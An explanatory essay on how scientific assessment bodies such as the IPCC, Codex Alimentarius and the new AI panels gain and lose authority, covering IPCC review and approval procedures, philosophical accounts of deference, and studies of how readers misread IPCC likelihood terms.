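# Independent Scientific Assessment Bodies: How They Gain and Lose Authority, and What This Means for an AI Panel

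## What scientific assessment bodies are and how they work

A scientific assessment body is an organisation that gathers the existing research on a contested subject, judges how reliable it is, and publishes the result for decision-makers. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988 by two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. Its counterpart for nature is the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012. Other bodies have covered radiation, the ozone layer, farming and chemicals. Since 2023 governments have started two on artificial intelligence: the International AI Safety Report, a series chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel).

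None of these bodies can order anyone to do anything. A government can ignore a finding it dislikes, so a body has influence only if governments and others accept what it publishes. Some bodies have kept that acceptance for decades, while others disappeared after one large report or lost their funding.

### What counts as an assessment

The usual definition of an assessment comes from *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006), the opening chapter of a comparative study. The chapter defines an assessment as a formal effort to bring selected knowledge together and make it public "in a form intended to be useful for decision making". "Formal" here means that an outsider can tell fairly easily who took part, what they produced and who issued it. The decision makers can be companies, laboratories and campaign groups as well as ministries. The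 definition allows for assessments that carry out new studies, but most bodies do little or none of that, and the word normally means a formal, public effort to gather and judge existing knowledge.

Four neighbouring activities are easy to confuse with it.

Research produces new findings, as when scientists measure carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. The IPCC does not run studies or monitor climate data; its authors read the papers based on such measurements.

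Private advice may draw on the same papers, but it stays with the person who asked for it. When a chief scientific adviser briefs a minister in confidence, for example, nobody else can check or cite the advice.

Standard-setting means setting a common method or threshold for others to follow. The IPCC does some of this alongside its assessments. Its task force on greenhouse gas inventories writes the methods countries use to calculate and report their emissions, which are closer to an accounting manual than to a judgement about the climate.

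Regulation imposes binding rules, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does when it limits what a car may emit. Some assessments come close to regulation. Clark and his co-authors count the work of scientific committees that recommend catch quotas under fisheries treaties as assessment. A recommended quota is nearly a rule, but it becomes binding only if the member states adopt it.

Assessments in this sense are common. Clark and colleagues estimate that two or three global assessments a year appeared on climate change, ozone depletion and acid rain alone from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s. By 2003, large assessments were under way on at least a dozen issues.

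### Who does what in the IPCC

The IPCC has the most elaborate procedure of these bodies, and founders of later bodies have often used it as a starting point. Its rules now fill several dozen pages, as Leclerc notes in *Procedures*, and they grew more detailed as the panel ran into trouble and made compromises.

The IPCC's highest body is the plenary, where its 195 member governments decide whether to write a report, what it should cover, when it is due and how much to spend. Only 106 countries sent delegates to the March 2026 session in Bangkok (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)*, 2026). The plenary decides by consensus, so a minority can hold up a decision. In December 2026, governments again put off agreeing a timetable for the current set of reports (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

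For each assessment cycle, the plenary elects a bureau of climate experts from all regions. Its members are the chair and vice-chairs of the panel and the leaders of its three working groups and inventory task force. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III ways of cutting emissions. The bureau chooses the authors and steers the work.

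The authors are scientists who volunteer their time. Coordinating lead authors run a chapter, lead authors write its sections, and contributing authors supply text, graphs or data on particular points. Review editors, normally two to four per chapter, check that the authors have dealt properly with review comments, but don't write any of the text.

A permanent secretariat in Geneva handles administration. It helps gather nominations, keeps the lists of experts, and receives reports of errors after publication. Each working group also has a technical support unit. Every country names a focal point, an official who collects comments from its ministries and sends them in as one set.

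### One report, step by step

The volume on physical science in the Sixth Assessment Report, which Working Group I produced between 2017 and 2021, shows how these people interact.

AR6 began with scoping. Some 200 experts from 60 countries (Climate Centre, *'AR6' scoping meeting underway in Addis Ababa*, 2017) met in the first week of May 2017 to draft an outline for the whole assessment. The bureau had chosen them from people nominated by governments, observer organisations and the bureau itself. The plenary approved the outlines that September. Governments therefore decide which questions a report will address before writing begins.

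The next step was to choose the authors. Under the implementation plan for the volume (IPCC 2017), nominations opened on 15 September and closed six weeks later, with selection due in late January or early February 2018. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, but the bureau makes the selection and may add people it knows from their publications. Under the IPCC's rules (IPCC 2013), it has to aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and of men and women, and a mix of experienced people and newcomers. A team should have at least one member from a developing country and normally two or more. The bureau then reports to the plenary on how far it met these aims.

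Drafting took up most of 2018 and early 2019, with lead authors due to meet in Guangzhou and then in Vancouver. Lead authors give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may use government or industry reports if they check the quality themselves, but not blogs or social media. They express key findings in a fixed vocabulary of confidence and likelihood, so that "very likely" means the same thing in every chapter. They must also record any scientifically valid view that they cannot reconcile with the majority view.

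Three rounds of review followed, each with a different readership. The dates come from the IPCC's own record of the volume.

- **Experts, on the first draft:** 29 April to 23 June 2019. Reviewers put themselves forward, and the IPCC accepts those with relevant expertise.
- **Experts and governments together, on the second draft:** from 2 March 2020. This round also covers the first draft of the summary for policymakers, the short version that most officials will read. It should have closed on 26 April, but the pandemic stretched it to 5 June.
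- **Governments alone, on the summary:** 4 May to 20 June 2021.

Authors have to consider every comment. Once the report is out, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see which changes a government requested in writing and which of them were made.

The last stage is endorsement, and here the summary and the chapters part ways. Governments *approve* the summary line by line: they discuss and agree every sentence, with the authors present. They only *accept* the chapters. Acceptance means that governments regard the chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without having negotiated the wording, and the cover has to carry a notice that the report is "not approved in detail". (There is a third grade, *adoption*, section by section, mainly for the longer part of the synthesis report that closes each cycle.)

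About 300 delegates took eleven meeting days, online, to approve the Working Group I summary, according to Bansard, Eni-ibukun and Davenport's *Summary of the 54th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2021). Delegates first commented on a passage in plenary. The report's authors then withdrew to consider the comments and propose new wording. Next, the passage went to a contact group, which is a smaller negotiating meeting. If that failed, the delegates who still disagreed met in a "huddle". The passage then returned to plenary.

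The first headline of the summary went through this process. The draft read "human influence has warmed the climate system". Luxembourg, with several European and island states, wanted to add the word "unequivocally"; Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed the addition. The authors offered another version, and further talks produced "human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean, and land". Saudi Arabia still objected to the adverb, and India argued that confidence differed between the three. The co-chair replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed with her. Saudi Arabia accepted it after a small edit. The claim became stronger but narrower, because "climate system" covers more than the three parts the authors could vouch for. This is only one example, so it doesn't show how such bargaining generally affects a text.

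The authors are in the room to keep the summary consistent with the chapters. If the agreed summary and a chapter no longer match, the authors may also edit the chapter, and they must list such changes in writing. Through this process, the people who will use the findings agree to them in public. The IPCC factsheet *How does the IPCC approve reports?* (2013) justifies the process on the grounds that endorsement by governments underpins the report's authority.

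The IPCC also has a procedure for handling mistakes. Anyone can report an alleged error to the secretariat, which passes it to the current leaders of the working group. If they and the original authors cannot agree, the case can go to outside experts. If that fails, the IPCC may post a "contested erratum". The procedure covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, so later discoveries have to wait for the next report.

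The volume took four years and three months from the scoping meeting to approval on 6 August 2021, about four months longer than planned. The full cycle is longer, because it runs from the election of a bureau to the synthesis report. According to the dates in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute over the next reports, the first cycle lasted 21 months, from November 1988 to August 1990. The sixth lasted almost seven and a half years, and each one in between took longer than the one before. IPCC documents attribute the length of the sixth to the pandemic and an unusually large number of reports, but that can't explain why the earlier cycles kept getting longer.

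### Choices open to a founder

Little of this is required. Someone setting up a new body must make at least four major choices, and founders have decided each one both ways.

Membership is probably the most important difference between assessment bodies. The members of the IPCC and IPBES are governments, which commission the reports and approve the summaries. The UN AI Panel instead has 40 individual experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The radiation committee UNSCEAR is in between, because its members are states but the people they send are scientists.

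A founder also has to decide whether the body should continue after its first report. The IPCC completed six assessments between 1990 and 2023, and its staff and rules carried over from one to the next. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the UN Environment Programme commissioned, published a single volume in 1995 and then ended. A one-time assessment costs less and avoids arguments about a next cycle.

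Some assessment bodies belong to a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires its parties to review their controls at least every four years on the basis of expert assessments, which its panels exist to provide. The IPCC has no formal link to a treaty. It is four years older than the UN climate convention, and Clark and colleagues cite it as a body that became a main source for a treaty without one.

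Assessment bodies are funded in different ways. The IPCC depends on a trust fund that governments pay into. The fund also helps scientists and delegates from poorer countries take part. IPBES accepts contributions from companies and foundations as well as governments. A single country can also cover much of the cost, as the United Kingdom has done for the International AI Safety Report by providing its secretariat.

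### Eleven assessment bodies

| Body | Founded | Sponsor | Members | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) | 1955 | UN General Assembly | 31 states, which send scientists | Active |
| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) | 1972 | US Congress | Professional staff under a board of 12 legislators | Congress ended its funding in 1995 |
| Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG) | 1986 | World Meteorological Organization, UN Environment Programme, International Council of Scientific Unions | Seven experts | Last met in 1990 |
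| IPCC | 1988 | World Meteorological Organization, UN Environment Programme | 195 governments | Active, in its seventh cycle |
| Montreal Protocol assessment panels | 1989 | Parties to the protocol | Experts in a personal capacity | Active |
| Global Biodiversity Assessment | 1993 | UN Environment Programme | Experts | One report, 1995 |
| International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) | 2004 | World Bank, UN Food and Agriculture Organization and five others | Governments, with civil society on the bureau | One set of reports, 2008 |
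| IPBES | 2012 | Member governments | About 150 governments | Active |
| International AI Safety Report | 2023 | UK government, with about 30 countries | Independent experts, with an advisory panel of government nominees | Active |
| Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution | 2025 | Member governments, with the UN Environment Programme | Governments | Starting up |
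| UN AI Panel | 2025 | UN General Assembly | 40 experts in a personal capacity | In its first term |

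## What authority means for a body that cannot command

Four of those eleven bodies no longer exist, but survival is a poor measure of authority. A sponsor can close a body whose reports everyone accepts, or keep funding one that ministers have ignored for years.

Authority here means an audience's readiness to accept a body's findings without checking them. It depends on the audience, so the same panel can have authority with a health ministry but not with a farmers' union. It also depends on the subject, and a reader who accepts the IPCC's figures on sea level may not accept its view of carbon taxes. Authority also comes in degrees. An official may rely on a finding for a speech but order a separate study before building a sea wall.

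Authority can be confused with influence, fame, trust in a chairperson and legal force. Influence is a change in beliefs, agendas or policies that would not have happened without the assessment. A body can have authority without influence, as when a ministry trusts it completely but its report only confirms what the ministry already thought. A body can also influence a government that dismisses its report, because that government may change its policy if its trading partners believe the report. Fame is attention, and a body can be famous because many people distrust it. Trust in a chairperson may not last after the chairperson leaves. Some readers probably accept the International AI Safety Report because Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and nobody will know how many until someone else does. The IPCC has had five elected chairs since 1988, and governments have kept commissioning reports from it under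 each of them. Legal force obliges people to act on a text whether or not they believe it.

### Why anyone would defer

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another", as a minister can seem to do when she defers to someone else's judgement. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities earn their standing by helping people do what they already had reason to do. Under its normal justification thesis, a doctor has authority over a patient if the patient would probably do better, by his own reasons, to follow the doctor's orders than to work out the treatment himself. Under its pre-emption thesis, the doctor's order then replaces the patient's own weighing of those reasons, rather than becoming one more reason to weigh.

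Suppose an engineer designing a harbour wall has read twenty papers and expects the sea to rise by 40 centimetres during the wall's life, while the IPCC estimates 60. She defers to the IPCC if she builds for 60, whereas splitting the difference at 50 would treat its estimate as one more opinion. Splitting the difference would make sense if she had evidence the IPCC lacked, but its assessment drew on thousands of papers that probably included her twenty, so her estimate adds almost nothing. She can still agree with the IPCC for her own reasons because, as *The Service Conception* notes, Raz never meant deference to exclude other reasons that support the same conclusion.

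One standard objection to Raz's account of authority is less troubling for assessment bodies, because Raz was writing about directives and these bodies issue none. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that Raz gives "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. A man might do better by following his accountant's every suggestion, but that gives her no right to his obedience. This is a serious problem for an account of governments and courts. The IPCC claims no right to obedience, so it needs only the weaker point that people can have good reason to rely on someone who knows more.

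Findings also differ from orders because people cannot believe something just because they are asked to. "Taking a finding as given" therefore has to mean using it as a premise in a plan or an argument, even if one privately doubts it.

A harder problem is how the engineer can know that deferring will make her more accurate. According to *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021), the legal theorist Margaret Martin thinks that Raz's two theses undermine each other. A version of that worry applies to the engineer, because to be sure that the IPCC's judgement is better than hers, she would seem to need the evidence she is supposed to set aside.

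In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) suggests a solution, which is to assess the speaker instead of the subject. He imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing vehicle. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. He then loses that reason, even though he has learned nothing about the cars that have already passed.

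Goldman mainly considers a layperson facing two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence that person can use: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, whether other experts agree, how people qualified to judge expertise rate each of them, their interests and biases, and how often they have been right. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are the right criteria but denies that laypeople can use them to settle hard cases. For instance, a practised debater working for an industry may out-argue a real expert, and it takes an expert to notice. Levy concludes that people mostly use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, so the criteria give little help to someone who starts out trusting the wrong people.

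If Levy is right, a new assessment body can't gain authority by argument alone with an audience that trusts none of its authors or sponsors. It needs a link to somebody the audience already believes. Government nomination of authors may supply one, because a ministry can find its own scientists listed in an IPCC chapter. Levy writes about individuals, so extending the argument to ministries is an inference.

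Some ministries have scientific expertise of their own. Goldman borrows the philosopher Philip Kitcher's distinction between two ways scientists judge each other. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's claims with her own opinions on the same subject. In indirect calibration, she relies on the opinions of people she has already tested that way. A country with a large meteorological service can directly calibrate an IPCC chapter on rainfall, then extend its trust to chapters it knows less about. A small island state may have to rely on other people's judgment from the start.

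In *On the role of contestations, the power of reflexive authority*, the political scientist Michael Zürn (2020) applies these ideas to international organisations, which are often tiny compared with the states that listen to them. He calls their authority reflexive, meaning that they make requests instead of demands, and states defer while keeping the right to question each request. The authority covers only one function, like that of a fitness instructor who can tell the head of a large company how to exercise but not how to run the company. This helps with the engineer's problem, because an audience can monitor a body's procedures and past record without redoing its work. But such deference is easy to withdraw, which may be why bodies that depend on it spend so much effort on procedure.

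Other scholars of international relations doubt that superior knowledge explains so much. Vincent Pouliot questions whether states defer to international bodies because they "know better", and thinks that hierarchies based on coercion are just as important. Deitelhoff and Daase (2020), in *Rule and resistance in global governance*, argue that Zürn's focus on willing deference misses some aspects of subordination. Zürn replies to Pouliot and other critics that every authority relationship mixes recognition with coercion, and that one with no recognition at all would be tyranny, which is rare among international organisations. Assessment bodies have almost no means of coercion, but pressure can reach a government through third parties. When lenders defer to a credit-rating agency, a finance minister has to care about the rating even if he thinks it is nonsense. Likewise, an oil exporter that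 doubts the IPCC may have to deal with courts and investors that trust it.

### Four test cases

Suppose a panel publishes a correct report on groundwater and nobody reads it. Its members are experts in what Goldman calls the objective sense, because they know many truths about groundwater and can use them to answer new questions. But authority depends on reputation, that is, on whether people *believe* they are experts. Being correct gives the panel no authority, and an unread report has no influence. The panel could still have authority, since ministries may trust it thoroughly but have no groundwater decision to make. Presenting them with one of its findings when they do have such a decision would test whether they trust it.

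Now suppose another organisation, which the same ministries regard as a mouthpiece for the bottled-water industry, reissues the report word for word under its own name. This time the ministries order a study of their own. The evidence and arguments are identical in both versions, so authority can't be a property of the text. An official who recognises the original might still accept the reissue, but she would then be relying on the original panel.

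The third report is about dams, and only campaigners against dams cite it. They take its findings as given, but they don't satisfy the definition if they would have discarded the report had it found the opposite. An audience must be ready to take the body's word before it knows what the finding is. An unwelcome finding is therefore a much better test of authority than a welcome one, and agreement from people who already held the view is almost worthless as evidence. The report might still have influence, for instance if it gives the campaigners better numbers to persuade somebody else with.

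The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies set up in the early 1960s, writes international food standards, such as the maximum residue of a veterinary drug allowed in meat. For residues and additives, it relies on risk assessments by a separate expert committee. Governments were free to ignore its standards for three decades. The standards gained legal weight in 1995, without any change in the science behind them, when the World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures came into force. Under the agreement, a country's food rules are presumed lawful if they conform to Codex standards. A country with stricter rules needs a scientific justification and may lose a trade dispute without one.

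Political fights followed. In July 1995 the Codex commission adopted limits for several growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, over the objections of European governments, which banned such beef. In 2012 it adopted limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67. The expert committee had found the residues safe in both cases. In 1998 the European Union (EU) lost a WTO case about its hormone ban, but it kept the ban despite retaliatory tariffs from the United States and Canada. Codex standards had legal force over the EU, but the EU did not accept Codex's authority on this subject. The lack of conflict before 1995 may not have been evidence of authority either, because many governments had little reason to check a standard until the trade agreement gave them a stake in it.

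### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

The best-known account of why audiences accept some assessments and not others comes from the Global Environmental Assessment project, which also produced the usual definition of an assessment. Clark and colleagues began by asking why some assessments changed a great deal and others had little apparent effect. They expected to find the answer in the content of the reports and in the ties between their writers and users. They also expected credibility to matter, but were open to finding that other things did too.

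A review halfway through changed the project. In almost every case, the researchers decided, the report was the wrong thing to study, because the influence came from the long process of meeting, analysing and arguing around it. They also concluded that sound science was only one of three requirements. Potential users had to see an assessment as credible, but also as legitimate, meaning that its process was fair and took account of the people concerned, and as relevant to a decision they faced. (The project's word for relevance is "salience".)

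Salience, credibility and legitimacy are all judgements by an audience. One report can be credible to glaciologists, irrelevant to a mayor and illegitimate to a delegation whose scientists were not invited to take part. In the project's Indian case, for example, global assessments had much less influence than they did in developed countries. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) reports the same kind of variation in American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. People on different sides of a boundary, such as the one between science and policy, differed in how they perceived the three attributes and how much they valued each one. A biologist and a trawler captain may therefore disagree about whether a fish count is credible and about how much its credibility matters.

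Credibility is close to authority but narrower. An official may believe a finding is scientifically sound and still refuse to use it because her country had no part in producing it. Or she may believe it only because her own staff checked it, in which case the body has no authority with her even though she accepts its finding.

Efforts to raise one of the three attributes can lower another. For example, a panel of the most cited specialists may impress other scientists, but if nearly all of them come from a few rich countries, other governments may think the process unfair. Adding authors whom those governments trust can make the process seem fairer but reduce the panel's actual or apparent expertise. Line-by-line approval gives governments a fair hearing, but it also gives critics a reason to suspect political editing. The attributes can also support each other, since reviewers from more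 countries may catch more local errors. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues (2002), in *Information as Influence*, describe how a body can balance these pressures by adjusting its rules on who takes part, how to frame the problem, and what to cover.

Clark and colleagues wrote that passing a threshold on credibility, fairness and relevance "appeared to be" necessary for influence, though not sufficient. The second point is easy to accept, because even an assessment that decision makers think passes all three will change nothing if they have already fixed their goals or think that other countries respond only to power.

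The first half needs more caution because the project compared case studies. The published volume contains nine: two on international agendas, four on countries or groups of countries, and three on local decisions, such as whether farmers in Zimbabwe used rainfall forecasts when they planted. Most of the local cases don't meet the project's own definition of a global assessment, but the editors included them for their detail. The project's stated aim was to develop propositions and leave hypothesis testing to later researchers. The editors also separated five propositions supported by most of the cases from four more speculative ones that rested on one or two. A single influential assessment that lacked one of the three attributes would disprove the claim that all three are necessary, and nine cases are far too few to rule out such an assessment.

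The project's researchers also broadened their measure of influence. At first they looked only for changes in policy and behaviour, but this missed slow and indirect effects. Projections of sea-level rise, for example, had little direct effect on coastal management in Maine and Hawaii, but over time they contributed to wider changes in how people there dealt with the issue. The researchers therefore began to count changes in who took part in a debate, what participants believed and how they framed the problem. This broader measure is more realistic, but makes it harder to show that an assessment caused the change.

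The volume offers five lessons for people who run assessments. They should concentrate on the process more than the report, work on relevance and legitimacy as well as credibility, and plan for several audiences, since no two will judge the work the same way. They should also involve stakeholders and use existing networks, and they should expect influence to build over years. These are sensible rules of thumb, and the editors suggest using the underlying propositions "tentatively and cautiously".

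### Circularity, power and exclusion

If a researcher concludes that a ministry found a report credible because it followed the report's advice, then credible reports have influence by definition, and the three-part scheme explains nothing. The idea of a threshold makes this worse. Nobody has said how much legitimacy is enough, so after any failure an analyst can say that one of the three was too low.

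The remedy is to measure the judgements separately from the outcome, and preferably before it. An interviewer can ask officials whether they think a panel is fair while they are still deciding what to do, then see whether the answers predict their decisions. The project made a partial start on this after its halfway review, when the authors returned to their cases to look more systematically at how users saw each assessment, and the editors added new cases. However, the idea had come partly from the old cases, so they could illustrate it but not test it independently.

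A different objection is that interests and power decide what governments do, and assessments only make those decisions look better. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that many scholars of international relations hold something like this view. Governments suspect other governments of using information to manipulate them, and they are least likely to listen when security or a large part of the economy is at stake.

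The strongest evidence for this in the project's own work comes from studies of acid rain. Stacy VanDeveer's *European Politics with a Scientific Face* (1998) examines how states on the edge of Europe, many of them formerly communist, took part in assessments under the convention on long-range air pollution. He suggests that officials from these states mainly learned from the assessments where the large European countries intended to take policy. When those countries agreed on what to assess and which goals the work should serve, officials elsewhere concluded that they needed to take notice. His later chapter in the project's volume likewise attributes the assessments' growing influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely to changes in the wider politics rather than in the assessments themselves.

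An official can use a report to predict what Germany will do without caring whether its chemistry is right. The report then has influence over that official but little authority. If officials did this, it counts against the claim that an assessment must be credible to its users to be influential. The assessments may still have needed credibility with the large countries whose agreement others were watching, but that would support the claim only for powerful audiences.

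Another case in the same volume suggests the opposite. Liliana Andonova compared how people in Poland and Bulgaria responded to assessments that the European Union and the World Bank commissioned. She traced the differences to how the assessments were run, from data collection to the final reports. Poland and Bulgaria differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much process matters in general. Still, both were former communist states dealing with the same powerful outsiders, so power alone does not easily explain why they responded differently.

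Governments often don't know their own interests, though the argument from power also assumes that they do. A country can't tell how much it stands to lose from a thinning ozone layer without relying on somebody's science, and it can't solve the problem alone. Clark and colleagues think that governments are more open to new information in such situations. The argument from power is probably strongest where governments already know what a finding will cost them, as oil exporters do.

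Miller and Erickson, in *The Politics of Bridging Scales and Epistemologies*, argue that global assessments help determine who has a say in world affairs, and that by presenting science in a single framework, these assessments too often exclude people from global decisions. This criticism exposes a gap in the three-part scheme, which is based on what *potential users* think. A fishing community that will live with a decision but has no part in making it may not count as a user. The definition of legitimacy includes the concerns of relevant stakeholders, but somebody has to decide who is relevant. An audience can also believe a process was fair when it wasn't, so the scheme can help explain why an assessment succeeded without showing that it deserved to.

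### How bodies wither, and how authority shows

Withering is a loss of authority or capacity, and it takes four forms. In *abolition*, the sponsor withdraws the mandate or the money, as Congress did to the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In *replacement*, another body takes over the task. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases met for the last time in 1990, two years after two of its three sponsors founded the IPCC. In *deadlock*, the body still exists but its members can't agree on what it should do or publish. The IPCC's repeated failure to settle a timetable for its current reports is a partial deadlock. A body is *ignored* when it keeps publishing but its audiences stop relying on it.

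Abolition and deadlock take away a body's capacity but may leave its authority intact, since people can go on citing the reports of a body that no longer exists. A body that is ignored keeps its capacity but loses authority, which is easy to miss because it still has a budget, a staff and a list of publications. A planned ending, such as that of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which delivered the single volume it set out to produce, does not count as withering. One form of decline can also lead to another. A body that nobody uses is easy to abolish, and a deadlocked one gives others a reason to set up a rival. Zürn cites research by Julia Morse and Robert Keohane showing that actors who are unhappy with an international institution rarely leave it and more often set up a competing one. For bodies with many member governments, replacement may therefore be a greater danger than abolition.

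Authority is a readiness to accept a body's findings, so an observer has to infer it from behaviour. One of the best signs is that opponents argue from the same report. For example, a coal exporter and an island state may both accept the IPCC's estimate of how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit, and disagree only about who should emit it. Other good signs are that a ministry relies on a finding it would have preferred not to hear, or stops paying for its own review of the same evidence. Downloads, press coverage and praise at a launch are weak signs, because they reflect attention or politeness.

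Fights over wording are harder to interpret. Zürn points out that conflict over an institution doesn't prove that it is unimportant, and may suggest that it matters. In 2021 Saudi Arabia and India contested a single adverb in the IPCC's summary, presumably because they expected other people to take the sentence as given. But countries fought just as hard over the Codex votes, where the legal consequences are enough to explain the effort. How the losing side behaves afterwards is more informative. The European Union was still rejecting the hormone limits long after it had lost the vote.

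## Credibility and the weight of expert agreement

Few readers of an IPCC report can test its findings directly. A treasury official, for example, can't rerun a climate model, but she can find out how the authors were chosen, who criticised their drafts and how they responded. She may also take the experts' agreement as a reason to believe them, though how good a reason it is depends on how they came to agree.

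### Procedures that outsiders can inspect

Assessment bodies can publish their criteria for choosing authors to address the suspicion that someone has filled a chapter with friends. The IPCC's bureau picks the author team, but it has to tell governments how well the team meets the criteria.

Review addresses a different suspicion, that authors ignored what they didn't want to hear. *Peer Review* (2022), a chapter by a lead author of the IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science, compares the process with that of a journal. A journal's referees can recommend rejection, while IPCC reviewers can only recommend changes. But the IPCC asks more of its authors, who must answer every comment and give a reason if they reject it. Readers who think the authors dismissed an objection too easily can look up the published exchange.

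IPCC reports take a great deal of work to write and review. According to the IPCC, 31 coordinating lead authors and 167 lead authors wrote the 2021 volume of the sixth assessment, and 36 review editors oversaw their replies to review comments. The volume cites about 14,000 publications and runs to about 2,500 pages. The IPCC counts 1,891 individual reviewers and 47 governments, which sent 23,462 comments on the first draft, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 in the final government round. The total is 78,007, or nearly 400 for each author. The three volumes of the sixth assessment together drew almost 200,000 comments, more than twice as many as the fourth assessment.

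A large number of comments doesn't prove that anyone dealt with them well. *Peer Review*, an account by a lead author, reports that comments on the first draft took months to reach authors, who had by then rewritten much of the text. One of the three review editors on the lead author's own chapter was exceptionally diligent, and the other two were less so. Reviewers sign their comments, so a famous name may carry extra weight. An IPCC survey of the volume's authors (2023) found that outdated tools for handling comments added to the burden. Still, the lead author thought that review had improved the draft dramatically, and that reviewers with no scientific affiliation had occasionally caught significant errors.

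Review works less well when reviewers object to how authors have framed an issue. Many reviewers of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming were uneasy that the draft made one method of removing carbon dioxide from the air look viable on a large scale. The method is to grow plants, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide released. The framing survived, partly because the authors replied that their mandate did not let them prescribe policy. Outsiders can see from the published replies that the authors answered, but they still have to judge whether the answer was any good.

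Review editors are supposed to help with this. Under the IPCC's rules, they can't be authors or reviewers of the chapter they oversee. They must make sure genuine controversies appear in the text, and they report in writing to governments.

Two further IPCC procedures let a reader trace a finding to its source and challenge it. A sentence in the summary should lead to a chapter section that explains which evidence the authors used and how they weighed it. If the authors used an unpublished document, the secretariat keeps a copy. If the original authors deny a reported mistake, the case can go to a committee of at least three experts who had no part in the chapter, with two months for each main step. The IPCC's chair appoints that committee, so a determined sceptic may still feel the IPCC is judging itself.

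### What "very likely" means, and what readers think it means

Authors also have to say how sure they are. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the two-scale system that the IPCC still uses.

Authors base their confidence in a finding on whether the evidence for it is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement about it is low, medium or high. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and increases with both evidence and agreement, but no formula converts the nine possible combinations into the five levels. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two ratings without assigning a confidence level.

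Likelihood is a probability, and authors use it only when they can put numbers on an outcome from statistics, models or expert judgement. It differs from confidence, since a gambler can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The likelihood terms also overlap, because "likely" covers 66% to 100% and so includes "very likely".

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether readers understand these terms. They recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois and showed them 13 sentences from, or adapted from, the 2007 IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they thought possible. One group saw only the words, and another could open the IPCC's key at any time. Two more groups saw a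 numerical range printed beside each term, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading, words alone | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | not tested | not tested |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | not tested | not tested |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
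| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | not tested | not tested |

The "words alone" column combines the first two groups because the key helped little. Even when readers could open the key with a click, only 6% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%. A quarter of all the volunteers took the term to mean less than 70%. Printing numbers in the sentence cut the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

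One American university town is a narrow sample, so Budescu and others repeated the test on more than 11,000 people in 24 countries. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority read "very likely" as around 70%. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that overall, 27% of readers understood the terms as the IPCC intended, rising to 40% when they saw numbers. *Lost in translation?*, a separate comparison, found that Chinese readers were further from the intended meanings than British ones.

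Two IPCC authors disagreed about what to do when they spoke to Verma, Howgego and Padma, who covered the study for the news site SciDev.Net. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason for change, because officials from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had seriously objected. This is a weak defence, since someone who takes "very likely" to mean 70% wouldn't know there was anything to object to. But the experiments tested the general public, and officials who negotiate these texts for a living may understand the terms better. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) pointed out that the numbers defining these terms were in a footnote to the summary at the time.

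The choice of words can also change what readers believe about the scientists. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments. In one, 481 British residents read a scientist's forecast that a rise in temperature was either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Both groups put the probability at around 20%, but 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". The IPCC recommends "unlikely" for low probabilities, so its readers may think experts disagree when they don't.

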